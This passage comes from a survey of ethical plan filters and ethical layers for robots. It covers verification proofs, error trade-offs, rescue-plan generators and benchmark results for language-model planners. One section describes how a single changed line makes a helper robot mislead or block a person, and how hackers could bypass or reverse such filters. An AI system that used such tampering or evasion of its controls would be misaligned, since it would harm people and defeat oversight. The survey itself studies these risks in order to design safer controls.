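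An earlier version, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, sets out three tests in detail. For the generalization test, let *C*(*a*) be the reasons of an agent *a* and *A*(*a*) the action. The rule passes if

◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ),

where *P* means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everybody with the same reasons could act the same way and that the reasons would still hold. Stealing a watch from an open display because one wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone did the same, shops would add security and thieves would no longer get away with it. An ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, simply to arrive sooner, fails if drivers would start to ignore sirens as a result. The philosophy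 supplies the condition, and evidence about shopkeepers or drivers settles whether it holds.

Under the utility test, the action must produce at least as much expected benefit as any alternative that passes the other two tests. This differs from the utilitarian test for whole plans, which compares a plan with every reachable state, no matter how the robot gets there. If throwing the soup worked slightly better than dropping it, the whole-plan test would remove the plan to drop it. If throwing failed one of their other tests, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would discard it before comparing benefits.

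The autonomy test bans actions that conflict with another person's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two action plans conflict if both actions cannot happen together and the reasons for both can apply at once. Someone about to cross a road to a bus stop presumably plans to cross only if no car is coming. Pulling them out of the path of an unseen car therefore doesn't violate the test, because their reasons for crossing do not apply. For the same reason, a robot may stop a person who thinks the kitchen floor is solid. But if the person knows about the hatch and means to go down to the cellar, the same grab of the arm could be a violation, because the person's reasons are different.

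The autonomy test seems too lenient about risk. In Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's driving example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes because the driver can believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking is surely right here, but by the same reasoning, a plan that injured somebody nine times out of ten could also pass, because a harmless outcome remains possible. The utility test would have to reject such plans, but the example never reaches that test because only braking passes the autonomy test.

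A filter could use these tests only if it received the planner's reasons along with the plan. The tests may be better suited to engineers, who could apply them before the robot goes into service. In the traffic examples, the agent is the designer of the vehicle's software, who can test a rule once and has time to gather the evidence.

### When the robot is unsure of the facts

Most rules need a fact to be true or false, but a robot's sensors usually leave some uncertainty. The common solution is to set a threshold of certainty, as Arkin's governor does for identifications.

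A confidence threshold is cautious when an identification permits an action, because an unsure robot may not attack, but it can be unsafe when a fact triggers a prohibition. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and a robot is 60 per cent sure that the cellar hatch is open. The program records "hatch open" as false, so a rule against leading anyone towards an open hatch does not apply. It would be safer to require the robot to be at least 80 per cent sure that the hatch is *closed* before it leads anyone that way.

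Uncertainty grows when a rule depends on several facts. If a rule applies only when three statements are true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that the rule applies is only about 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, assuming the errors are independent). A program that marks each statement as "true" before combining them ignores the remaining 14 per cent chance that the rule does not apply.

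### Predicting what a plan will do

Vanderelst and Winfield distinguish two ways to predict the result of an action. In one, the robot stores associations, in the simplest case as a table that lists the usual consequences of delivering a package to each room. Engineers can write the table, or the robot can learn the associations from experience. Looking up an answer takes little computation, but a new situation may have no reliable entry.

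The alternative is simulation, which the Ethical Layer uses. The robot runs models of its own controller, the people nearby and the surroundings, and checks where everyone ends up. This can give correct answers in situations the robot has never encountered, so engineers don't have to list every hazard in advance. Simulation takes more computation, especially when it is more faithful, so the designer has to choose a level of detail that lets the robot compare several options before it must act.

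Vanderelst and Winfield used a very simple simulation with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot carried the Ethical Layer, and the other stood in for a human. There were two places to go, and either could be dangerous. About once a second, the program made these calculations:

1. It guessed the "human's" destination from the direction of its gaze.
2. It assumed that the "human" would walk there in a straight line.
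3. It simulated both robots' movements for each option, and assumed that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
4. It measured the predicted final distance *d*, in metres, between the "human" and the dangerous place, and converted it into a safety score.

The score was

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

which is close to 0 at the dangerous place and close to 1 far away from it. The program considered the "human" safe if *q* was above 0.75. Solving for *d* gives about 0.36 metres, so in practice the rule was "the human must not end up within 36 centimetres of the danger". The layer used the scores mainly to rank options, but a cut-off like this is all that a filter needs. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily and report that others gave similar results.

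The stand-in human was easy to predict. It walked at about 3 centimetres a second, so it hardly moved between predictions. A real person walks more than a metre in that time, and may look at a window while heading for the door. Vanderelst and Winfield call a general and reliable model of human behaviour a "daunting challenge", though they think models for particular settings, such as a factory floor, might be enough.

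### Harms that a simulation misses

Better models of movement would help with collisions and falls, but not with every kind of harm. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation works for questions of safety but not for risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They think simulating how information spreads might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not within a family or among a few health workers. If a care robot tells a woman that her father has stopped taking his tablets, a simulation of the room can predict that she will hear it. But whether the robot has invaded his privacy depends on what he agreed to, which the simulation does not include.

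Dennis and Fisher use smoking as their example for autonomy. People are allowed to smoke in their own homes, so a home robot should perhaps check that the owner knows the risks and after that leave the owner alone. The robot has to find out what the owner knows and wants, most obviously by asking.

Deception is another harm that a prediction of physical outcomes can miss. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, borrow a case from the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot is trying to get Frank, an elderly man, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can falsely tell him that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. If both plans work, a simulation of Frank's health gives the same result for each. The deontological test distinguishes the plans because lying has a negative value whatever it achieves.

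Dennis and Fisher therefore propose giving each kind of ethical concern its own source of evidence, with a separate component to weigh the results. A simulator could provide evidence about safety, while another source tracked what each person had consented to. They note that researchers have hardly explored how to gather such mixed evidence, and that many demonstrations simply give the robot the facts it needs.

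### What the errors add up to

Every practical filter will produce some false accepts and false rejects, because its facts and predictions can be wrong. The number of each depends heavily on how common bad plans are.

Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 plans, and 1 per cent of them violate a constraint. The filter catches 95 per cent of the violating plans and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the others.

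| | Removed | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that violate a constraint | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Plans that violate none | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The filter cuts the share of bad plans from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. But 495 of the 590 plans it removes, or about 84 per cent, are good. Good plans are so much more common than bad ones that the small share removed by mistake outnumbers the bad plans caught. If about five in six of the robot's refusals are of harmless plans, people may well start to overrule it or switch the filter off.

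With the same filter, a larger share of removals are mistakes when the planner produces fewer bad plans. If 10 per cent of the plans were bad, 32 per cent of the removals would be mistakes, but if only 0.1 per cent were bad, about 98 per cent would be. A removal is therefore weaker evidence that the plan was bad when the planner is better.

If a filter removes plans by risk score, as the robot arm's governor does, lowering the threshold catches more bad plans and removes more good ones. To put numbers on this, assume that the scores of good and bad plans each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the middle row is the filter just described:

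| Threshold | Violating plans that pass | Good plans removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1,660 | 94% |
| Middle | 5 | 495 | 84% |
| High | 17 | 99 | 54% |

No threshold improves both numbers at once. Improving both requires better evidence, for example from a sharper camera or a more accurate model of how people walk, which moves the two curves further apart. The figures also hold only if the planner does not keep submitting new versions of a rejected plan until one gets through, which would raise the number of false accepts.

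The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 12 more bad plans but loses 396 good ones, or 33 good plans for each bad plan stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only 4 more bad plans and loses another 1,165 good ones, or about 290 for each. A hospital might accept that loss to stop a robot from scalding patients, but probably not to stop it from interrupting their conversations.

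## Why the filter is kept separate and what can be proved about it

Engineers can sometimes prove that a filter applies its rules correctly to the facts and predictions it receives, but they cannot guarantee that those facts and predictions are true. Such a proof is much easier when the filter is a separate component. The alternative is to spread ethical checks through all the robot's software. Vanderelst and Winfield think brains probably do something similar, but they recommend a separate layer for robots because of its practical advantages.

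### The advantages of a separate filter

The biggest advantage of a separate filter is that people can rely on it without trusting the planner. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, whose navigation software uses probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce unsafe movements. A separate safety program has one rule, to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. While the stop signal is on, another small program replaces every speed command to the motors with zero. In simulation, the navigation software often steered too close to walls and objects, and the stop rule still triggered several times after the team adjusted the navigation settings. The navigation and safety systems share a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say a finished version should keep them fully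 separate.

Engineers can also fit the same filter to different robots, or change its rules for a new setting, without rebuilding the planner. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate component with nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions, with later exceptions overriding earlier ones. For example, when a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already done that, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The team can add or remove rules with little effort, and the checks cause negligible delay. The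 component does more than filter, because its rules tell the robot what to do as well as what to avoid.

After an accident, a separate filter gives investigators one place to look. The ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built in 2019 has a logging module modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It keeps time-stamped records of the positions of the robot and the person, every option the layer considered, the predicted results, the rules it applied and its final choice. They argue that sensor data alone would not be enough, because an investigator also needs to see how the program got from the data to the decision. They want outsiders to be able to read these logs, whereas some car manufacturers have let only their own experts read the data recorders in their cars.

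Some of these advantages do not require a small filter or explicit rules. A large neural network could serve as a separate filter on several robots and would catch some of the planner's mistakes. It could log its decisions, but not a chain of rules that explains them. Changing what it forbids might require retraining. Of these advantages, proof depends most on the filter being small and having explicit rules. The original Ethical Layer gave each option a single score, which was efficient and easy to tune. Bremner and colleagues replaced the score with explicit comparisons because the score was hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers can give a verification program infinitely many cases to check.

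### Checking every possible case

Model checking is an automatic way to find out whether a program, or a model of it, can ever break a stated rule. Ordinary testing tries some of the possible inputs, whereas a model checker works through all of them:

1. It runs the program until the program needs information, such as whether a person is close to danger.
2. It supplies one possible answer and lets the program continue.
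3. When the run ends, or reaches a state that the checker has already examined, it goes back to the latest question and supplies a different answer.
4. It repeats this until no untried answers remain.

If a run breaks the rule, the checker reports it as a counterexample, which helps engineers find the mistake. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a care robot whose designers accidentally made it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker finds that if somebody is on the floor while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, the robot responds too late.

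A successful check proves only the rule as the engineers wrote it. For the nuclear inspection robot, Benjumea and colleagues proved the formula

G(too close → F stopped),

in the same notation as the rule about the cellar hatch. Their safety requirement was that the robot must stop immediately, but the formula requires only that it stop at some point, because their tool cannot express time limits. "Too close" and "stopped" are also just entries in the program's memory, and the program records "stopped" as soon as it has sent the stop signal. The evidence that the wheels really stop comes from laboratory tests, in which the team moved obstacles into the robot's way and it stopped every time.

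### What Bremner and colleagues proved

The decision module that Bremner and colleagues verified in 2019 ranks tasks by rules based on Asimov's laws of robotics. Keeping the human away from danger comes first, followed by obeying orders and then protecting the robot. If two tasks are equal on all three, the module compares how far the robot would walk or how long it would wait. The team used a model checker to prove three properties, each of which compares the selected task with an alternative:

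- **Human safety:** either the selected task does not put the human in significant danger, or the alternative would put the human in greater danger.
- **Obedience:** if the selected task leaves the robot further from its ordered objective, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- **Self-protection:** if the selected task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either leave it much further from its objective or bring the human much closer to danger.

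| Tasks available | Assumptions about the inputs | States in the model | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None about consistency | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None about consistency | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

One extra task makes such a difference because the module compares tasks in pairs. For each pair, the comparisons of human danger, obedience and robot danger each have three possible results (the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal), and the tie-break has two. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Two tasks form one pair, but three tasks form three pairs, so the number rises to 54³, or 157,464.

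Many of those combinations are impossible. For example, task 1 cannot be safer than task 2 if task 2 is safer than task 3 and task 3 is safer than task 1. The team therefore ran the checker under the assumption that the comparisons were consistent. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that this consistency follows from how distances and times work, as long as no two tasks have exactly the same value. Engineers could also use a second program to check for violations of the assumptions while the robot is operating.

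The proof that the module selects a task at all also required the assumptions. Without them, the checker quickly found a counterexample in which inconsistent comparisons left no best task, so the module selected nothing. The three properties do not rule out this failure. They only restrict which task the module may select, so a module that never selected anything would satisfy all of them.

The proof shows that the module chooses correctly given its inputs, but not that the inputs are true. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop before reaching the danger, the module can pick the wrong task without violating any of the properties. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that in an unpredictable world a proof can cover the program's reasons for a choice but cannot guarantee that the choice turns out well. The checker also worked on an automatic translation of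 the module's code, so an error in the translation could invalidate the result.

The proof also covers only three tasks, while in one of Bremner and colleagues' robot experiments the module chose among five, two from the ordinary controller and three added by the layer. Bremner and colleagues say that checking three tasks is enough because the layer adds three, but the module also compares those with the controller's two. The result probably extends to five tasks, since the module uses the same pairwise comparisons, but this needs a separate argument. Checking every case directly looks infeasible, because five tasks form ten pairs, which gives 54¹⁰ cases, or about 200 million billion.

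Most of this difficulty comes from ranking. A plain filter tests each plan independently, so engineers need to check its rules for only one plan, however many the planner proposes. If the rules depended on 15 true-or-false facts, the checker would have to try 32,768 combinations. Checking one plan is not enough for rules that compare a plan with its alternatives, such as the utilitarian test.

### Proofs about the surroundings and about programs

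In an earlier study, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled the robot's surroundings as well as its decisions. Their model was based on an experiment in which a small robot tried to stop two others, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. They replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

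The checker proved that a human never fell in if the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that human. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole was sometimes in the robot's way. A related tool then calculated the probabilities, which were very different from the experimental results:

| | Grid model | Robot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 100% | About 58% |
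| Both humans saved | About 28% | 9% |

In the model, one human never fell in and the other fell with probability 0.71875. These results differ from those with real robots mainly because the grid was so crude. Real robots take time to cross an arena, and the robots playing humans walked steadily towards the hole instead of moving at random. Dennis and colleagues then verified the decision program without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions and let the checker attach any combination of four bad outcomes to each, which makes 65,536 cases. Their proof, which does not depend on the grid, shows that the program selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action has the same prediction.

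Some plans are themselves programs, which limits what any filter can prove about them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Suppose a plan tells a robot to search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and to open the cellar hatch if it finds one. The plan is safe only if no such number exists. That claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. Observing the program for a million steps might not show whether it is safe.

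A time limit makes the question answerable, but for some programs an always-correct filter must run for nearly the whole limit. Random programs rarely caused this problem in Pérez-Acle's simulations, so it matters mostly when someone designs a program to defeat the filter. The problem doesn't arise with a fixed list of ten household tasks that each end within a set time.

### What to prove when people disagree

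The proofs for the ethical layers show that a program follows its rules, but people may disagree about what the rules should be. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a real problem from the development of a smart home to explain why it is not enough to ask the people affected to approve the rules, which is a common answer to such disagreement.

If a fire broke out at night, the home could turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The developers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. They applied the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. Because people needed the lights to see their way out, the program treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

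Each number and each causal statement looked reasonable, so people could easily have approved them all without noticing the result. The developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, since using electricity does not itself help anyone escape.

They recommend proving both that the program correctly follows the chosen ethical theory, as in the proofs about the ethical layers, and that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios where people agree, such as evacuating the house in a fire, day or night. The smart home passes the first check but fails the second, which suggests that the problem lies in the rules or the values. In a true dilemma, engineers can still prove that the program follows the chosen theory, but not that they chose the right theory.

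### Whether other software can get round the filter

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) object that ethical controls are "dangerously brittle" if they sit above the operating system, the software that runs all other programs. Thieves who stole a military robot could delete its ethical controls and keep the rest. New modules could also cause harm even if each one passed an ethical check at installation.

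Their example is a care robot with a poor patient. One module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs, and another records that the patient needs money. According to the robot's own data, it must have money to give any away, it can get money only by selling drugs, and illegal acts are forbidden. Each module passes a check on its own, but a theorem prover that combines all these statements finds a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want the operating system to contain an "ethical substrate" that would have to approve every action and, ideally, every new module.

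This argument is more about where to put the filter than against having a separate one, because the substrate would itself be a separate component. Arkin's governor sits in front of the actuators, where other modules cannot bypass it as long as somebody makes sure there is no other route to the motors. For the nuclear inspection robot, Benjumea and colleagues proved that the program in front of the motors obeys the stop signal, but their proof leaves out the messaging system. Another program might still be able to send commands to the motors directly, and the operating system seems a good place to prevent this.

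The drug example is less of a problem for a plan filter, which tests the plan and not the modules behind it. A ban on illegal acts would remove the plan to sell drugs if the filter classified the sale as illegal. The robot would still have contradictory duties, which the substrate could detect earlier, when someone installed the new module. But every module would have to give the substrate a list of what the module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and the substrate would have to reason about all the lists together. That would make it much harder to verify than a small filter. The substrate might not stop the thieves either, since people with full control of a robot may be able to replace its operating system.

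### How one changed line turns the layer against people

A proof also stops applying if somebody later changes the rules. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) shows how small such a change can be. Two humanoid robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the human player and had to choose between two buttons. The other, a helper, had the right answer and could walk to either button, point to either button or do nothing.

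The helper's ethical layer predicted the result of each option and calculated two scores, *q*ₚ for the player and *q*ᵣ for the robot. A score was close to 1 if the player or robot would end up far from the wrong button. One line of code determined how the layer used the scores:

| Version | Value to maximise | What the helper did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₚ | Pointed to the right button when the player headed for the wrong one |
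| Competitive | *q*ᵣ | Went to the right button itself, even if this blocked the player |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₚ | Pointed to the wrong button when the player headed for the right one |

A robot that can predict what will help a person can use the same predictions to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings, and above all hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Manufacturers could prevent users from editing the rules, encrypt them, or have the robot check them against a secure server. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that these measures would stop determined hackers, who could steal the keys. They conclude that the danger raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

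A plain filter is less dangerous. The altered layer could do so much harm because it generated its own options and made the robot carry out the one with the highest score. If a hacker reversed the filter in the original soup case so that it returned only plans that break a rule, the robot would push the person aside. It would not throw the soup at them, because the planner never proposed that. If engineers let the layer propose plans so that it can rescue people, they also give a hacker more ways to cause harm.

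A plan filter also needs a different response to tampering. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot whose rules fail the server check should carry on without its ethical layer. Without the filter, however, every plan would pass, so it would usually be safer to block every plan until somebody restores the rules.

One of the main advantages of a separate filter is that a hospital can adapt it to its own patients, and fixing the rules permanently would prevent this. As a compromise, staff could choose among several sets of rules that engineers have already verified, and the robot would reject any others.

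## Harm through inaction and the plans nobody proposed

In the original soup case, the filter leaves two plans. The robot can go round the person (plan B) or wait (plan C). Either way, the person with poor sight falls through the open hatch. Plan D would prevent the fall by having the robot put the soup down, warn the person and block the way, but the planner never generated it.

### Why no constraint can select the missing plan

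By definition, a filter can return only candidates that it was given:

*F*(*P*, *K*) ⊆ *P*.

No set of rules *K* can therefore select plan D unless D is in *P*.

A natural response is to add the rule "do not let a person come to harm". To apply it, the filter has to predict how each plan ends. In plan B, the robot is on its way to the dining room when the person falls. In plan C, the way becomes clear because the person has fallen. Both plans break the new rule, so the filter returns nothing:

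| Candidate plans | Rules | Permitted plans |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | No pushing | B, C |
| A, B, C | No pushing, no letting people come to harm | None |
| A, B, C, D | No pushing | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | No pushing, no letting people come to harm | D |

If the robot's fallback is to stop, the person falls anyway. The new rule helps only when D is on the list. In that case, a planner that favours fast delivery would probably choose B without the rule.

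A designer could soften the rule so that a plan breaks it only if another plan would have prevented the harm. B and C then both pass if the filter compares them only with the other candidates, since no candidate prevents the fall, but both fail if it compares them with everything the robot could do, as the Asimovian test does. To reject them, the filter must first establish that something like plan D exists. A component that can find such a plan could also propose it, which would make it more than a filter.

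Dennis and Fisher call ethical reasoning reactive if it only vetoes or ranks the plans that the underlying system suggests, and proactive if it can also suggest other courses of action. Bremner and colleagues point out that Asimov's first law requires both. It forbids a robot to injure a human being, which a filter can enforce, or to allow harm "through inaction". To obey the second part, a robot may have to do something unrelated to its own goal. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone must do to help others, but most people would expect a robot to at least warn someone about an open hatch.

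### Three ways to get the plan onto the list

One way is to list everything the robot could do. Winfield's group did this in 2014 with small wheeled robots, by dividing the floor into a grid and treating every square as a possible destination. Bremner and colleagues doubt this would work outside such a restricted setting. A floor of 3 by 2.5 metres has 750 squares with 10-centimetre sides. If a plan can have two stops, there are 562,500 plans, and simulating them at a thousandth of a second each would take more than nine minutes. The person would reach the hatch long before then, and the list still wouldn't include speaking or putting down the soup. Bremner and colleagues also object that engineers would have to alter the ordinary controller to make it produce the list, which gives up the benefit of a layer they can test separately.

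The planner could instead propose a few options chosen because they might help someone. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a robot whose ordinary controller estimates where a human is heading and adds points on that path to its list of destinations. The ethical layer only evaluates the list. This keeps the layer small, but Dennis and Fisher observe that such a controller already uses ethical considerations implicitly. The filter can still catch a harmful plan from a bad planner, but it cannot add a helpful plan that the planner leaves out, so people must again trust the planner to propose one. Engineers also have to build the helpful options into each new planner.

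The third remedy is to give the ethical layer its own plan generator, as Vanderelst and Winfield did in the 2016 version of their design. They suggest that a factory robot should always consider stopping a person who is approaching dangerous equipment, whether or not its controller generates that plan. The same generator could then work with different planners. However, adding it makes the ethical layer larger, harder to verify and, as the shell game showed, more dangerous if somebody tampers with it.

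Whether the planner or the layer generates the options, the list has to be short enough to check in time. In the 2017 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield are somewhat reassured by research on human reasoning, which found that people seem to weigh no more than two or three strategies at once. But people have a lifetime of experience to help them come up with good options, while a robot has only the rule its designers wrote.

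### How the 2019 layer generates and compares rescues

Bremner and colleagues built the third remedy into the layer that they later verified. As in the earlier work, one humanoid robot, a NAO, carried the layer and another stood in for a human. The arena held a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. The ordinary controller always proposed two tasks, going to A and going to B. About once a second, the layer went through these steps:

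1. **Simulation.** It predicted where both robots would end up under each task, much as the earlier layer did. It took the stand-in to be heading for whichever object lay closest to its line of travel, unaware of any danger.
2. **Trigger.** It checked whether every task would leave the human too near the danger. In most of the experiments, "too near" meant within 1.5 metres.
3. **Generation.** If so, it added three destinations on the human's predicted path. These were the earliest point that the robot could reach in time and two evenly spaced points further along.
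4. **Comparison.** It simulated the new tasks and selected the best of all five.

The trigger is itself a plan filter whose only constraint is that the human must not end up too near the danger. When no plan passes this filter, the layer requests more plans.

However, the generator stays off if any ordinary task keeps the human safe, even by objectionable means. If pushing the person aside in plan A happened to knock them clear of the hatch, a layer with this trigger would not generate plan D. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove plans that break other rules before checking the trigger.

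The comparison ranks the human's safety above orders, and orders above the robot's own safety. It treats all distances from danger beyond a threshold as equally good. Without the threshold, one extra centimetre between the human and the danger would outweigh any order, and the lower rules would rarely matter. If plans tie and the human is close to danger, an optional tie-break selects the plan with the shorter walk, because a NAO can fall over. Otherwise it selects the plan with the longer wait at the interception point, which leaves more room for errors in the predicted timing.

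Vanderelst and Winfield had combined everything into one number instead. In the 2016 version, with *q*ₕ as the human's safety score and *q*ₑ as the robot's, the total for an option was

- *q*ₑ + *q*ₕ, if nobody had given an order and the human was safe (*q*ₕ above 0.75)
- *q*ₕ, in all other cases.

The 2017 version gave obedience its own value. The score of an option that kept the human safe depended on the robot's safety and on whether the option obeyed any order. An option that endangered the human got the human's safety score.

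Putting these on one scale can give the wrong answer. Suppose nobody has given an order, and a rescue would leave the human 50 centimetres from the danger and the robot 20 centimetres from it. The rescue scores no more than 0.38. Letting the human walk on until they are 30 centimetres from the danger scores 0.62, although that distance is below the safety cut-off. The layer enforced the highest-scoring option whenever it led by at least 0.2, so here it would leave the human in danger and keep the robot safer. The published demonstrations worked as intended, but the formula allows this result. The ordered comparison avoids it, given a suitable threshold, because the robot's safety matters only when options are equally safe for the human.

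### The experiments with two robots

The first four experiments by Bremner and colleagues repeat those that Vanderelst and Winfield ran with the earlier layer, and the fifth adds the tie-break:

| Experiment | What the stand-in did | The robot's original task | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | Go to A (dangerous) | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | Go to A, on the stand-in's order | Went to A |
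| Saving the human | Walked towards A | Go to B | Intercepted the stand-in, then went to B |
| Saving the human and obeying | Walked towards A | Go to A, on the stand-in's order | Intercepted the stand-in, then went to A |
| Saving the human, with the tie-break | Walked towards A | Go to B | Intercepted the stand-in closer to A, then went to B |

Each row is a single demonstration run, which the team describes as representative of several runs with the same settings. The experiments therefore show that the layer can produce each behaviour, but not how often it does so. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of an experiment with the earlier layer, which is still too few to estimate how often a rescue would fail.

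The third experiment shows the generator in use. Going to A, B or the furthest interception point would have left the stand-in too close to danger. The two nearer points would have kept it safe at some risk to the robot, and the layer chose the one that exposed the robot less. The predicted travel times were wrong, so the robot arrived from the side instead of standing in the stand-in's path. It still stopped the stand-in because the layer kept updating the plan.

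In the fifth experiment, the team reduced the threshold to 1 metre and switched on the tie-break. The layer picked the middle interception point because the robot could wait there longer. This time the robot was on the path when the stand-in arrived. The interception was better but happened nearer the danger, so there would have been less room for a second attempt if it had failed.

These rescues were also unusually easy. The stand-in moved at about 2 centimetres a second, half the robot's speed, and its own collision avoidance made it stop when the robot came close. The layer then treated the stand-in as safe, and the robot left to carry out its task. A real person might walk around the robot, or set off again as soon as the robot left.

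### When the generator has the wrong idea

With a generator, the layer can choose from *P* ∪ *G*, where *G* is the set of plans the generator adds. If plan D is in neither set, the layer still cannot choose it.

In the soup case, the interception rule would add three plans, each sending the robot to a different place between the person and the hatch. The robot would step in front of somebody with poor sight while holding a bowl of hot soup. The simulator would predict that the person stops half a metre away, as the stand-in did, but this person may not see the robot in time. None of the three plans has the robot put down the soup or warn the person, because the rule generates only destinations.

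Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not generalise well and probably misses the best plan even in their own test. Their proofs cover the comparison between options but not the choice of interception points. They suggest a machine-learning method to search the robot's possible plans better, but that method needs a single overall score to optimise, which the 2019 design deliberately gave up.

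A generator can easily leave out a sensible plan. In an earlier test, Vanderelst and Winfield sent two stand-ins towards two dangerous places at once. They thought it reasonable for the robot to stop the one closer to danger first and then go after the other. They did not foresee that it would instead go for the slower one, which was further from danger. The layer selected the single move with the best result, and a two-stage rescue was not among its options.

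### Helping people who do not want help

A wrong prediction can also do more harm in a generator than in a filter. A generator that wrongly predicts an accident may cause the robot to block someone who was in no danger, whereas a filter that wrongly rejects a harmless plan usually just leaves the robot doing less than it could have done.

The 2019 layer assumes that the human never knows which object is dangerous. The robot would get in the way of someone who knows about the hatch and wants to go down to the cellar. Telling it to move would not work, because the layer ranks obedience below the human's predicted safety.

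Dennis and Fisher suggest asking people what they want before intervening, but a person two steps from the hatch may not have time to answer. Here, the warning in plan D seems better than blocking the way. It alerts someone who has not noticed the hatch and leaves the choice to someone who has, whereas blocking the way overrides both of them.

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a case with less time pressure, in which a robot reminds a patient to take medicine and the patient refuses. Under a rule from the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, the robot accepts the refusal if both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are below set thresholds. Otherwise it keeps reminding the patient. An ethical layer could easily apply this rule, using estimates of benefit and harm from a health worker or a database. But the rule lets the patient decide only when the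 decision matters little, and many patients would reject that limit.

### Whether planners now include the safety steps

Robots that plan with language models mostly rely on the second remedy, because their designers expect the planner to produce safety steps itself. These planners have far more information about kitchens and accidents than a rule that generates three points on a line. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they use it.

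The benchmark has 161 household tasks in a physics simulator, with 388 safety risks in total. At each step, the model receives camera images, a list of objects and its previous actions, and picks the next action from 18 skills such as opening, wiping or placing something. Some risks appear only as the robot works. For example, a robot that has to put an apple on a plate may find, after opening the cabinet, that the plate is dirty.

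Every risk has a safety condition that the simulator checks at a particular moment. For about a quarter of the risks, the robot must act before a risky step, for example by wiping a plate before putting an apple on it. For the rest, it must act afterwards, for example by turning off the stove. Checking only the final state would miss a robot that wiped the plate after putting the apple on it.

Lu and colleagues gave the models three levels of help. The prompt contained a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to identify the hazards before planning, or the exact safety conditions:

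| Model | Help in the prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Precautions taken before risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | Identify hazards first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | Exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Identify hazards first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
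| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact safety conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% |

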